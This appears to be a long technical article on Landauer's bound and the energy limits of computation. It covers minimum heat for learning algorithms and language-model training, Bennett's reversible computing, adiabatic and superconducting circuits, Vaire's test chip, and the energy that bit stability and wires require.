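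The second method is stochastic gradient descent, which is how developers train nearly all neural networks. It starts from a guess, reads a small batch of points, moves the slope a little in the direction that reduces the error on that batch, and repeats. One step takes in the old slope and B data points and returns the new slope. The new slope of each step is the old slope of the next, so when D'Ambrosia and colleagues add up the steps, the entropies of all the intermediate slopes cancel. After k steps from a fixed starting guess, the result is

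minimum heat = kT ln 2 × (k × B × entropy of one data point − entropy of the final slope)

This assumes that every batch consists of new points. The two formulas are then nearly the same, since kB is the number of points read. For both methods, the minimum heat grows almost in proportion to the amount of data.

Because of this cancellation, it is a mistake to count each overwritten slope as a separate erasure. Doing so would add about 20 bits per step, which is small compared with the 524 bits in a batch of ten points. The error would be much larger in a model with billions of weights, because every step rewrites all the weights and reads comparatively little data.

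For large n, D'Ambrosia and colleagues find that about 90% of the minimum heat comes from the precision of the numbers. Changing from 32-bit numbers to bfloat16 would reduce the entropy of a data point from 52.4 to 20.4 bits. Less noisy data lower the minimum only slightly, since a point at S = 25 still has 50.6 bits of entropy.

More data bring diminishing benefits. The expected squared error of the exact fit is the noise variance multiplied by (n − 1)/(n − 2), so with 102 points it is already within 1% of the lowest possible value, while the minimum heat keeps rising with n. In a simple model of profit from selling predictions, D'Ambrosia and colleagues find that the optimal data set gets smaller as energy gets more expensive.

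Regression is also a useful contrast to the neural-network layer, because its minimum erasure over the whole computation is not tiny compared with the number of operations. The exact method needs about 4n FLOP and must erase around 13 bits per FLOP, half of what one would get by counting each 32-bit operation separately. The two counts are this close because regression reuses little data, with each number taking part in only a few operations.

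Once the slope is known, each prediction takes one multiplication by a fixed number. That number stays in the machine, and rescaling a Gaussian value leaves its entropy unchanged, so the result holds as much information as the input. The calculated minimum is therefore close to zero for any nonzero slope.

D'Ambrosia and colleagues caution that multiplying by a fixed number is reversible for exact real numbers, but two different stored inputs can round to the same stored output. In a format with three binary digits, for example, the numbers between 1 and 2 are 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75. Multiplying by 1.25 turns 1.5 into 1.875 and 1.75 into 2.1875, and both round to 2. If the four inputs are equally likely, rounding loses half a bit on average. For models with many weights, D'Ambrosia and colleagues expect a minimum above zero even before rounding, because the output generally does not determine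 the input.

### The text that trains a language model

The regression formulas suggest a rough calculation for a large language model. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (Tkachenko, 2025) uses a training set of 1.5 × 10^13 tokens for its example of a large model. If each token holds no more than 17 bits, enough to pick one entry from a vocabulary of 131,072, the whole text holds at most 2.6 × 10^14 bits. Erasing all of it at room temperature releases at least 7 × 10^-7 joules, roughly the energy needed to lift a mosquito a few centimetres.

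Even this overestimates what the bound requires. Real text is predictable, so it holds fewer bits per token. The trained weights also retain some of the information, and a developer who keeps the text on a disk has not erased it.

The number illustrates how weak the bound is when applied to a whole training run, and it doesn't predict how much energy training could use. Tkachenko puts present hardware at about 10^-1 joules per training token, or 1.5 × 10^12 joules for the run. For a digital machine that discards 16 bits in every operation, he gives about 10^-8 joules per token, or 1.5 × 10^5 joules in total. This total is about 2 × 10^11 times the minimum for erasing the text. Both the per-operation total and the erasure minimum follow from kT ln 2, so a ceiling on AI training is uncertain by eleven orders of magnitude unless its author states which one it uses.

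### Networks that compute without stored bits

The per-operation count also assumes a machine that stores its intermediate results in bits. A bit needs two long-lived states, and resetting it means forcing the device out of one of them. Tkachenko analyses a machine without such pairs of states, in which each artificial neuron is a continuous physical quantity, such as a position. An elastic element pulls each neuron towards the value prescribed by the previous layer. The total energy is proportional to the sum of the squared differences between the actual and prescribed values, so each input has exactly one zero-energy state, in which every neuron has the value the network is supposed to compute.

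If the input changes slowly, the machine follows this state closely. Tkachenko proves that the machine's free energy, which sets the work needed for a slow change, is the same for every input and every choice of weights, so slow inference needs no net work.

At a finite speed the neurons lag behind and friction produces heat. The least possible heat is inversely proportional to the time allowed, down to the time the network needs to settle. Running it faster than that does not save energy, because the machine no longer completes the computation. At the fastest useful speed, the minimum is about kT for each dimension of the widest layer. For a layer 10,000 wide that is 10^4 kT, compared with at most 7 × 10^4 kT for erasing the inputs of the bfloat16 layer above. The first amount comes from friction and the second from erasure, but both grow with the number of values that enter the layer, not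 with the number of multiplications.

Unlike inference, setting the weights in this design releases a few kT per weight however slowly the machine runs. At one kT per weight, training a model with 671 billion weights would release 3 × 10^-9 joules in total. This is less than the figure for erasing the training text because the calculation covers acquiring the weights and leaves out what happens to the text afterwards.

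| Energy per token (joules) | Present hardware | Digital, 16 bits discarded per operation | Physical network, very slow | Physical network, fastest useful speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, 65 billion weights | 10^0 | 10^-8 | 0 | 10^-14 |
| Training, 671 billion weights | 10^-1 | 10^-8 | 10^-22 | 10^-14 |

These are Tkachenko's order-of-magnitude estimates. He correctly uses the per-operation count in the digital column as a benchmark for irreversible machines. His remark that digital computers dissipate energy by erasing bits for every weight is too general, because a digital machine that undid its intermediate results would avoid that erasure.

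The evidence behind the table is a computer simulation of a small network, with 64 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, that learned to recognise handwritten digits. The simulated work came within 4% of the theoretical minimum when the network ran slowly, but accuracy fell to chance when the input changed too fast. Tkachenko did not build the machine, and his theory does not cover attention or normalisation, both standard parts of current language models. It also leaves out storing the weights, converting data and controlling the device. Applying the theory to 65 billion weights means extrapolating from a network with 1,510 parameters.

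Whitelam (2025), in *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent*, makes a more concrete projection for a related kind of machine. His computer consists of 74 interacting units that fluctuate with thermal noise, and their values after a fixed time give the answer. He trained it to imitate an ordinary neural network that recognises handwritten digits. The network classified 97.3% of the test images correctly, and the imitation 92.0%. He trained and tested the computer in a digital simulation and built no hardware, although Tkachenko mentions that another group has built an eight-cell analogue processor that inverts matrices.

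Whitelam estimates that a physical version would use about 10^5 kT per image. The simulated heat was only about 10^4 kT, but his estimate also includes the energy to supply the pixels and, in the worst case, the couplings between units. For the original network, he assumes one picojoule (10^-12 joules) for each of its 26,432 multiply-and-add steps, for a total of about 5 × 10^12 kT. By these estimates, the physical version would use less energy by more than seven orders of magnitude.

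Nearly all of those seven orders come from the gap between real digital hardware and kT ln 2, so they are not an escape from Landauer's bound. Each multiply-and-add step is two FLOP, so at 10 bits per FLOP the original network would lose about 5 × 10^5 bits in bfloat16, which corresponds to 4 × 10^5 kT of heat. Whitelam's projection is only about four times lower. The input-output minimum is lower still. An image of 784 8-bit pixels holds at most 6,272 bits, and erasing them takes about 4 × 10^3 kT.

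### Why circuits release more than the minimum

A chip designer could object that no one knows how to build a machine that reaches the input-output minimums. Wolpert and colleagues, who reject the bound as a guide to real computers, point out that it can even be zero. When a clocked circuit runs repeatedly on independent random inputs, its states have the same distribution before and after each full cycle. Its entropy does not fall, so the bound for a cycle that includes loading the next input is zero, regardless of how much heat the chip produces.

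*Thermodynamics of computing with circuits* (Wolpert and Kolchinsky, 2018) makes the objection precise. The input-output minimum assumes a process that can act on all the variables at once, but each gate in a circuit acts on only a few. Suppose that two bits are random but always equal. Together they hold one bit of information, so the minimum heat released by erasing both is kT ln 2. Two separate erasing gates, each perfectly efficient by itself, release 2 kT ln 2 because neither can use the other bit.

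The heat a circuit adds in this way depends on its wiring. Condon and colleagues compare two circuits that compute the AND of n random bits and erase their inputs and intermediate values. In a chain, each gate combines the running result with one more input. In a tree, the gates combine the inputs in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. Both use n − 1 gates and have the same input-output minimum. The heat above that minimum never exceeds a fixed amount in the chain, however many inputs there are, but grows at least in proportion to n in the tree. This is probably because most of the chain's intermediate values hold hardly any information. After ten inputs, for example, the running result is 1 in only one case out of 1,024. In the tree, half of the gates are in the first row, and each of their results holds 0.81 bits. The tree is faster, finishing in about log2 n steps instead of n.

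The number of gates does not predict the extra heat either. For sorting n random bits, Condon and colleagues analyse a standard network whose number of gates grows as n(log n)², and find that its heat above the minimum grows only as n. When the same network sorts distinct integers in random order, the extra heat does grow as n(log n)², faster than the minimum. They also describe another circuit that sorts such lists with no heat above the minimum. The objection therefore holds for the circuits that people build, but a per-operation sum is still not a physical limit, because the extra heat depends on the circuit's design.

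A device also releases extra heat when it receives data with different statistics from those it was tuned for. Physicists call this extra heat the mismatch cost. A gate that erases a bit with exactly kT ln 2 of heat when 0 and 1 are equally likely still releases kT ln 2 when the bit is 0 nine times in ten. The bound for that bit is only 0.47 kT ln 2, so the other 0.53 kT ln 2 is mismatch cost. Tuning a gate closely to one kind of data can increase the mismatch cost when it receives another kind. An ideal eraser designed for bits that are 0 in 999 cases out of 1,000 releases about 5 kT ln 2 on average when it receives random bits. In general, the mismatch cost is kT ln 2 times the amount by which the operation reduces the relative entropy, in bits, between the actual distribution and the one that suits the device best. Relative entropy measures how far apart two distributions are, and is zero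 only when they are the same. According to Wolpert and colleagues, clocked digital computers cannot avoid mismatch cost, because they repeat the same physical process in every cycle while the distribution of their data changes.

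## Allowing for reversible computing and its costs

A computation needs to erase little information if the machine undoes its intermediate results instead of discarding them. People who derive compute ceilings from Landauer's bound often overlook this and treat kT ln 2 as a limit on all computation, or make the opposite mistake and assume that reversible computing has no overhead.

Gamal Eldin (2026), in *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems*, gives the limit as a formula. A system that uses power P for a time t can process at most

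C = P × t ÷ (kT ln 2) bits

and he calls this a "hard upper bound" on throughput. For the 400-watt chip he mentions, it comes to 1.4 × 10^23 bits per second at 300 K. That is the largest number of random bits the chip could erase in a second. It does not limit how many bits the chip could process, because some operations, such as flipping a bit, erase nothing.

The formula appears only in a background note in the supplement, and the abstract correctly limits the energy requirement to irreversible operations. The paper's main claim is that the uncertainty in a language model's output does not track whether its answers are right, and the measurements behind that claim don't use the formula. The mistake matters only to a reader who uses the formula as a compute ceiling.

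An article in Fanatical Futurist (2025) makes a mild form of the opposite error. It credits Landauer with the idea that a computer that erased nothing could, in theory, run without energy. But in 1961 Landauer expected that a machine that saved its history instead of erasing it would only postpone the erasure until its memory was full. His IBM colleague Charles Bennett found a way around this problem in 1973, but it takes extra time and memory.

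### Bennett's construction

Bennett's machine has a work tape, a history tape and an output tape. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) explains the method in this form:

1. The machine runs the program forwards and records every step on the history tape, so that no step destroys information.
2. It copies the answer onto the blank output tape.
3. It runs the program backwards. Each backward step uses the latest entry in the history to restore the previous state, and returns that entry to blank.

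| | Work tape | History tape | Output tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | input | blank | blank |
| After the forward run | answer | history | blank |
| After copying | answer | history | answer |
| After the backward run | input | blank | answer |

The history disappears without any erasure in Landauer's sense, because the rest of the machine always determines the entry that the next step clears.

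A three-input AND shows how this works with gates. A Toffoli gate flips a target bit when two control bits are both 1, and otherwise leaves it alone. To compute a AND b AND c, the machine first applies the gate to a and b, with a cell h that starts at 0 as the target, so that h becomes a AND b. It then applies the gate to h and c, with an output cell that also starts at 0 as the target. The output cell now holds the answer, and h still holds a AND b. Resetting h without using a and b would release at least 0.81 kT ln 2 of heat on average for random inputs. Applying the first gate again also returns h to 0, whatever a and b are, and has no minimum heat.

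Copying the answer onto blank tape also has no minimum heat, but it uses up the tape. Clearing an answer with an entropy of H bits, without using a second copy, releases at least H × kT ln 2 of heat. A machine with a finite output tape must therefore eventually release this heat if it keeps producing answers.

For the neural-network layer from the previous section, with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, a machine that discards both inputs of every operation erases about 2 × 10^9 bits. With Bennett's method, only the layer's inputs and outputs remain at the end, and clearing both lists separately erases about 2 × 10^5 bits, 10,000 times fewer. But the machine performs twice as many operations and has to store the history. If it keeps every product and partial sum as a 16-bit number, the history takes up 400 megabytes, twice as much as the layer's weights.

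The machine needs much less memory if it finishes one output at a time. It computes a single weighted sum, copies the result, undoes the computation and reuses the same memory for the next output. The number of operations still doubles, but the history never exceeds 40 kilobytes.

### Trading time for memory

Many programs are harder to split up. In a long simulation, each step depends on the one before, so the history grows with the running time. In 1989, Bennett addressed this by clearing parts of the history early and recomputing them when the machine needs them.

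Suppose a program has four equal stages, and the machine can store its complete state after each. State 0 is the input. If the machine has state 0, it can turn blank memory into state 1, or run the stage backwards to turn state 1 back into blank memory. The same is true of each later pair of neighbouring states.

The simple method makes states 1, 2, 3 and 4, then clears 3, 2 and 1. This takes seven runs of a stage and room for four states besides the input. Bennett's method takes nine runs, but needs room for only three states:

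make 1, make 2, clear 1, make 3, make 4, clear 3, make 1, clear 2, clear 1

A longer program can use the same trick at several levels, with each group of stages acting as one stage at the next level up. With groups of k and n levels, the program has k^n stages. It needs (2k − 1)^n runs and room for n(k − 1) + 1 states. For a program of 1,024 stages, the choices include:

| Method | Runs of a stage | States in memory | Steps per original step |
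|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every state until the end | 2,047 | 1,024 | 4.0 |
| Two levels, groups of 32 | 3,969 | 63 | 7.8 |
| Five levels, groups of 4 | 16,807 | 16 | 33 |
| Ten levels, groups of 2 | 59,049 | 11 | 115 |

The last column counts each run twice because the machine also has to undo its intermediate steps within each stage. Going from the first row to the second saves most of the memory but takes about twice as long. Further savings are small and take much more time.

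Reversible machines can match ordinary ones in either time or memory, but *Separations of reversible and irreversible space-time complexity classes* conjectures that they cannot in general match both at once, so some overhead is unavoidable. The paper proves this only for machines that can consult a certain black-box function.

Bennett's method also leaves the input in memory. If the answer determines the input, the machine can clear the input by recomputing it from the answer and using that copy to erase the original reversibly. Condon and colleagues point out that this takes as long as the slower of the two computations, the function or its inverse. For a program that multiplies two prime numbers, with the smaller listed first, the minimum erasure is zero because the product determines both primes. But to clear the primes using only the product, the machine has to factor it, and nobody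 knows a fast way to do that for large numbers on an ordinary computer, so a minimum of zero can be far out of practical reach.

### Hardware that recovers its signal energy

Reversible programs save no energy on ordinary CMOS, which turns its signal energy into heat at every switch. A wire in a CMOS chip has capacitance C and stores energy ½CV² at voltage V. When a transistor suddenly connects an uncharged wire to the full supply voltage, another ½CV² turns into heat in the transistor. When the wire discharges to ground, the stored ½CV² turns into heat as well.

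Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, describe the alternative, which engineers call adiabatic switching. The supply voltage itself rises gradually, so the wire's voltage is never far behind it. If the ramp lasts a time t and the path has resistance R, the current is CV/t. The heat is the square of the current times R times t:

heat per ramp = CV² × RC ÷ t

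Charging a capacitance C through a resistance R by ramping the supply voltage up to V over a time t loses about (RC/t)CV² when t is much longer than RC. A sudden switch loses ½CV², so the slow ramp loses a fraction 2RC/t of that, and doubling the ramp time halves the loss. When the supply voltage falls again, the charge flows back into the supply, which can reuse the energy in the next cycle.

The hardware can do this only if the logic is reversible. To drain a wire gradually, the circuit has to start from the voltage already on the wire, so it needs information about whether the wire holds a 0 or a 1. If it has discarded that information, it will sometimes connect a charged wire to a supply at zero volts, which dissipates the energy at once. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) notes that such a sudden jump dissipates energy proportional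 to CV², however slow the ramp is.

Slowing down has a limit even in a perfect design, because transistors leak a little current when they are off, and a longer step gives them more time to leak. Let L be the time in which leakage alone would waste as much energy as one ordinary switch. Then

loss per step, as a fraction of an ordinary switch = 2RC/t + t/L

The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, at t = √(2RC × L). As an illustration, take 2RC = 10 picoseconds and L = 10 microseconds:

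| Ramp time (nanoseconds) | Loss in resistance | Loss by leakage | Total loss | Times better than an ordinary switch | Gates for the same throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.001% | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 1.01% | 99 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 500 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1% | 1.01% | 99 | 1,000 |

A ramp time of 10 nanoseconds uses the least energy. Frank and Edwards apply the same rule when they let leakage reach half the total power in their adiabatic designs. A buyer who also pays for the chips would choose a faster ramp. If owning a gate costs 99 times as much per second as the electricity it leaks, the cheapest ramp time is 1 nanosecond, which needs a tenth as many gates and still gives a 99-fold gain.

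A real circuit achieves less of the gain. If small voltage jumps in a design waste an extra 1% of the energy that an ordinary switch dissipates, the design's minimum loss rises from 0.2% to 1.2%, and the gain falls from 500-fold to about 83-fold.

A fair comparison must also account for how often gates switch. Adiabatic gates usually produce each output together with its opposite, and one of the two charges and discharges in every cycle. An ordinary gate uses switching energy only when its output changes. If that happens in one cycle out of ten, a gain of 500 per switch falls to 50 per cycle. If the reversible program also needs 7.8 steps for each original step, the gain falls to about 6. With the most memory-saving schedule in the earlier table, which needs 115 steps per original step, the reversible machine would use more energy than the ordinary one.

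*RENESIS* (2026), which describes a tool for converting ordinary circuits into adiabatic ones, warns that an energy figure for an adiabatic circuit means nothing without its throughput, because any such circuit looks more efficient when it runs more slowly. Losses in the power supply can also distort a comparison. The supply has to produce several slowly rising and falling voltages in a fixed sequence, and the energy it wastes doing so cancels part of what the logic recovers. *RENESIS* counts only the charge that the logic draws, so its figures omit this loss.

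Energy and power are easy to confuse here. FirstPrinciples quotes Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the start-up Vaire Computing, as saying that halving the clock speed reduces the energy by a factor of four. Power does fall by a factor of four, but the energy per operation falls only by half, because the chip also performs half as many operations per second. Two slow chips therefore match the throughput of one fast chip at half the power, as the article concludes. Applying the factor of four to FLOP/J would overstate the gain by a factor of two.

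Bennett also imagined a computer with no driving force, which thermal motion jostles forwards and backwards through its program. He considered it thermodynamically reversible. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* disputes this, because such a machine behaves like a gas expanding into an empty box. It ends up equally likely to be at any stage of the program, so its entropy rises even though its internal energy doesn't change. A program of 10^12 stages adds only 40 bits of entropy, or 1.1 × 10^-19 joules at 300 K. Time is the larger problem, because a random walk needs on the order of 10^24 moves to cross 10^12 stages.

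### The disagreement between Frank and Wolpert

In January 2020, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy asked two specialists, Michael Frank and David Wolpert, about reversible computing and got opposite answers. Frank was then at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States and has since joined Vaire. Wolpert works on the physics of computation at the Santa Fe Institute.

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020) reports that Frank knew of no fundamental limit on how far engineers can improve the trade-off between energy loss and speed, though he allowed that one may exist. He thought the transition to reversible computing might take decades. Some computations, such as simulating a reversible physical system, need hardly any extra steps or memory when done reversibly. For others, designers would have to find a "sweet spot" where the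 energy saved outweighs the extra work. Frank estimated that reversible computing had received tens of millions in funding over several decades, compared with trillions for conventional computing. This funding gap helps explain why so few prototypes exist, but it isn't evidence that more money would produce a competitive chip.

According to Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), Wolpert argued that the erasure needed to reuse a reversible computer "wipes out any energy savings". He said the computer has to store enough information to undo its computation. Before the next job, it must erase everything it stored along the way, as well as the old input to make room for a new one. He added that statistical physicists mostly ignore reversible computing because they regard it as a non-starter.

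Bennett's backward run resolves the part of this objection about stored history. The machine must clear the history before the next job, but it can do so by reversing its steps, which has no minimum heat. In the neural-network layer, the history accounts for nearly all of the 2 × 10^9 bits, so most of the heat saving remains.

Wolpert is right about the input, and right that reversible logic cannot beat the input-output minimum, which applies to every machine. The disagreement seems to come from using different baselines. A reversible computer saves nothing compared with an ideal device that already reaches that minimum, but it can save a great deal compared with a machine that discards information at every gate, as all commercial chips do. A per-operation ceiling presented as a law of physics is based on the second kind of machine, so Wolpert's objection does not justify it.

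Several costs do remain after the backward run:

- **Inputs and outputs.** The machine has to erase any input it no longer needs, unless it can recompute that input from something it keeps. Old answers must go too. For the layer, this is the 2 × 10^5 bits already counted. A program that does little work on a lot of data saves correspondingly little.
- **Errors.** A step that goes wrong at random adds information that no backward run can remove. If one bit operation in a billion fails, each operation adds 3 × 10^-8 bits on average, and correcting the errors means erasing those bits. Over 10^12 operations, that comes to about 31,000 bits.
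- **Finite memory.** A machine without room for the history has to recompute more or erase some of it. Occasional erasure can be a good compromise. A network of 100 such layers could erase each layer's inputs once the outputs were ready, for a total of about 10^7 bits, compared with 2 × 10^11 if it discarded the inputs of every operation.
- **Losses in every step.** Condon and colleagues stress that a machine which loses a small fixed energy in each step still uses energy in proportion to the number of steps. Bennett's method increases that number.

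The first two costs come from Landauer's bound. The others depend on how much memory the machine has and how well engineers can build it.

### What engineers have built

Prototypes so far show that circuits can recover part of their signal energy. None comes close to the gains in the projections.

Sandia has worked on adiabatic CMOS for years. According to Sandia News, the team's contributions include a new family of fully adiabatic logic circuits and the fabrication of a test chip. Frank and Edwards say the design of one such chip was completed in August 2020, but the energy figures they present come from simulations and models. In a simulation with a simple load, their power supply had a quality factor of about 3,000, so it would lose about 0.2% of its stored energy per cycle.

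Frank and Edwards also modelled future CMOS up to 2037. They found that adiabatic switching could improve efficiency by a factor of about 100 over conventional switching at its own best voltage, or about 400 if both use the voltage that suits adiabatic switching. These gains apply at very low power per chip. Cutting power a hundredfold slows a conventional chip a hundredfold but an adiabatic one only tenfold, so adiabatic chips do relatively better as power falls. The model leaves out the extra circuitry of a reversible design and one form of leakage.

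Even in that model's best case, each switching event loses 9.9 × 10^-20 joules, about 34 times kT ln 2, the minimum for erasing one random bit, at 300 K. This would be a great improvement on present chips, but the hardware would have to improve further to perform more operations per joule than the per-operation ceiling allows.

Vaire, a London company founded in 2021, has published the most concrete measurements. Its first test chip, Ice River, combines simple reversible logic with an on-chip power supply. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, the chip drew about 30% less energy in an August 2025 test than a regular chip doing the same computation. Frank told the magazine that no earlier chip had combined the two features. Outside engineers welcomed the result but warned that the technology is slow and that using more chips to compensate raises the cost.

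Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarises a report in EE Times, gives energy-recovery factors at 500 MHz of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. The factor is the energy an ordinary abrupt supply would use divided by the energy Ice River used, so 1.41 means 29% less energy, in agreement with Science News. A heading in the article misstates the 1.77 as "177 Fold", which is 100 times too large, and a hurried reader could easily carry that error into a forecast.

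Both results fell short of the factor of two that Vaire had expected. Clarke reported the company's simulated figure in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, before the chip arrived. Earley told him the team had deliberately kept the logic simple and unoptimised, and that a second chip would aim for competitive performance, power and area. Kahn (2025) reported in May that Vaire's early tests suggested it could halve the electricity for many computations, but noted that nobody had independently verified this. Vaire's long-term goal, according to eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*, is an AI processor with nearly 4,000 times better energy efficiency. Fanatical Futurist puts this 10 to 15 years away.

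University groups are working on related circuits. In *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic*, Pyrzowski, Łukowski and Todri-Sanial (2026) designed a library of gates that recover part of their energy, and compared them with conventional CMOS. The gates, designed for a 16-nanometre process, used the least energy when the supply voltage followed a nearly triangular wave.

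Superconducting circuits are another candidate because they carry current without ordinary resistance. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) presents a design that recycles 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next, according to the paper's own analysis.

| Circuit | Speed or conditions | Times less energy than the comparison | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice River, capacitor array | 500 MHz | 1.77 | measured |
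| Ice River, adder | 500 MHz | 1.41 | measured |
| 16-nanometre gates (Pyrzowski and colleagues) | best settings | up to 3.83 | design study |
| 16-nanometre adder (Pyrzowski and colleagues) | triangular supply wave | up to 5.3 | design study |
| Superconducting logic (*Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*) | cooling not included | about 30 | paper's analysis |
| Future CMOS (Frank and Edwards) | very low power per chip | about 100 to 400 | model |
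| Vaire's planned AI processor | 10 to 15 years away | about 4,000 | company goal |

The rows of the table compare different things, so the figures shouldn't be ranked against each other. The measured gain for the adder is 0.15 orders of magnitude, while the company's goal is 3.6.

Some superconducting results do not involve reversible logic. In *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, Amir (2026) reports on a memory bit at −269 °C that can flip using an estimated five times the minimum energy physically required. Flipping a known bit has no such minimum, so the comparison makes sense only for overwriting an unknown one. Amir also notes that the energy used for refrigeration offsets much of the advantage. If "five times" refers to the bound at −269 °C, the total energy, even with an ideal refrigerator, is at least five times the room-temperature bound.

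### How to word a ceiling

"Physics allows at most 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP/J" is wrong because it omits the assumption behind the number. A correct version is "A computer that erases 10 bits per operation and releases the heat into surroundings at 300 K can perform at most 3.5 × 10^19 operations per joule." The formula that multiplies power by time needs the same qualification, since it counts only erased bits.

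For a computer that undoes its intermediate results, the energy has two parts:

energy ≥ kT ln 2 × (bits erased over the whole computation) + (number of steps × loss per step)

A reversible computer uses energy to erase bits, including those that error correction removes, and loses energy at each step, including the steps it runs backward. Landauer's bound gives the minimum energy for the erasures. The loss per step depends on the hardware and its speed, so anyone deriving a ceiling for reversible machines has to state a value for that loss and say where it comes from.

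## Separating the physical law from the costs of reliability, wires and memory

In present chips, switching a single logic gate releases tens of thousands to about a million times kT ln 2. Most of a chip's energy goes into things that Landauer's bound does not cover, such as protecting bits from thermal noise, sending them along wires and fetching them from memory. An author who leaves this energy out gets a ceiling that no chip of the present kind could approach. Other authors include it, as a forecast of real hardware must, but wrongly call the result a thermodynamic limit. The amount of energy depends on voltages, materials and layout, which engineers can change.

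### The energy that keeps a bit stable

A memory device holds a bit with an energy barrier between its two states. Thermal motion constantly jostles the device and occasionally gives it enough energy to cross the barrier, which flips the bit. *Energy-efficiency Limits on Training AI Systems using Learning-in-Memory* (Chen, Leugering and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard formula for the chance that one jostle flips the bit, which is about exp(−E/kT), where E is the barrier's height.

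Engineers often give E in electronvolts (1 eV is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules). At 300 K, kT is 0.026 eV. The last column below assumes 10^12 attempts per second, close to the fastest switching rates Chen and colleagues cite.

| Barrier | Barrier ÷ kT | Chance of a flip per attempt | Average time until a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 eV | 3.9 | 0.02 | 48 picoseconds |
| 0.5 eV | 19 | 4 × 10^-9 | 0.25 milliseconds |
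| 1 eV | 39 | 1.6 × 10^-17 | 17 hours |
| 1.5 eV | 58 | 6 × 10^-26 | 500,000 years |

Raising the energy barrier from 0.1 to 1 eV takes ten times the energy and makes a flip about 10^15 times rarer. A bit that has to survive many thermal attempts to flip it therefore needs a barrier of dozens of kT, and the device must put about that much energy, called the bit energy, into representing it.

A bit energy of 1 eV is 56 times kT ln 2, but a device need not lose that energy as heat when the bit changes. Physics requires a loss of only kT ln 2, and only when the device erases a random bit. CMOS loses the whole bit energy at every switch. According to *Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes* (2017), only adiabatic mechanisms avoid losing about the whole bit energy in each operation.

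Taking 1 eV as the minimum heat per erasure gives 6.2 × 10^18 erasures per joule instead of 3.5 × 10^20, which makes the ceiling about 50 times too low. Landauer recalls that people in the 1950s already treated the energy associated with a logic step as energy that the step had to dissipate.

Some physicists defend the higher figure. *Critical Remarks on Landauer's principle of erasure-dissipation* (2014) treats the barrier energy as the minimum heat for a single bit flip, and objects that Landauer and later experimenters ignored the energy needed to raise and lower the barrier. This is a fair description of chips, since operating the switches produces most of the heat in CMOS. But the energy used to control the barrier is a physical limit only if no mechanism can recover it, and adiabatic circuits already recover part of theirs.

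Real transistors use far more than 1 eV per bit. Miller (2016), in *Attojoule Optoelectronics for Low-Energy Information Processing and Communications*, puts the energy for switching a CMOS gate at 5 × 10^-17 to 3 × 10^-15 joules. Even the lower figure is about 300 eV. Designers can't keep lowering the voltage to save energy, because the barrier that blocks current in a switched-off transistor shrinks with it, and electrons begin to leak across.

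### What a clocked machine has to lose

For one broad class of machines, greater reliability does require dissipating more heat. *Balancing Error and Dissipation in Computing* (Riechers, Boyd and colleagues, 2019) considers devices whose control signal is the same forwards and backwards, like the square-wave clock voltage in a microprocessor. It shows that such a device must dissipate about kT ln(1/ε) in certain operations, where ε is the probability of an error.

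The argument starts from a general result about thermal motion. A process that releases heat Q is exp(Q/kT) times as likely as the same process in reverse, with the control signal also running in reverse. When the device resets a bit to 0, a stored 1 nearly always becomes a 0. If the control signal is symmetric in time, its reverse is the same signal, so the reverse process is a 0 turning into a 1 during an ordinary reset, an error that happens with probability ε. The forward process is therefore about 1/ε times as likely as the reverse, so Q must be about kT ln(1/ε).

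For an error probability of 1.6 × 10^-17, this comes to 1 eV, the same as the barrier for that error rate in the table. The energy requirement applies only to inputs that the operation would not restore if performed twice. Resetting a stored 0 is exempt, so the average for a random bit is half as much, or 28 times kT ln 2. Bit flips and the Toffoli gate are also exempt because they undo themselves when repeated. But an operation that moves a device through three states in a cycle is not exempt, even though it is logically reversible.

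The one-particle memory avoids this extra dissipation because its control sequence is not symmetric in time. Erasure removes the wall, pushes the piston in, puts the wall back and pulls the piston out. Run backwards, the sequence pushes the piston in, removes the wall, pulls the piston out and puts the wall back, which randomises the bit instead of erasing it.

So kT ln(1/ε) is a limit for symmetric clocking, not for computing in general. *Refining Landauer's Stack* (2020) adds that only the kT ln 2 part of the work is recoverable in principle under symmetric control. It also notes that asymmetric control saves energy only if the asymmetry requires no energy, which is not the case in modern computers. An author can use the higher figure for a clocked chip if they state the type of control with the ceiling.

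### Moving a bit along a wire

Moving a bit erases nothing, so Landauer's bound sets no minimum on the heat released. Many physicists once thought that sending a bit required at least kT ln 2 of energy, because an analysis of ordinary electromagnetic transmission gives that minimum. Landauer (1996), in *Minimal Energy Requirements in Communication*, argued that this is a special case and proposed other transmission methods to show that there is no unavoidable minimum.

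*Molecular Electronics* accepts that a slow, noiseless transmission can use arbitrarily little energy, but cites Lev Levitin's result that a noisy channel must dissipate at least kT per unit of information. Levitin and Toffoli, in *Thermodynamic cost of reversible computing*, extend this concern about noise to the error correction that reversible computers need. Whether noise sets such a minimum hardly matters for a compute ceiling, because even kT is more than a hundred million times smaller than the energy it takes to send a bit across a chip.

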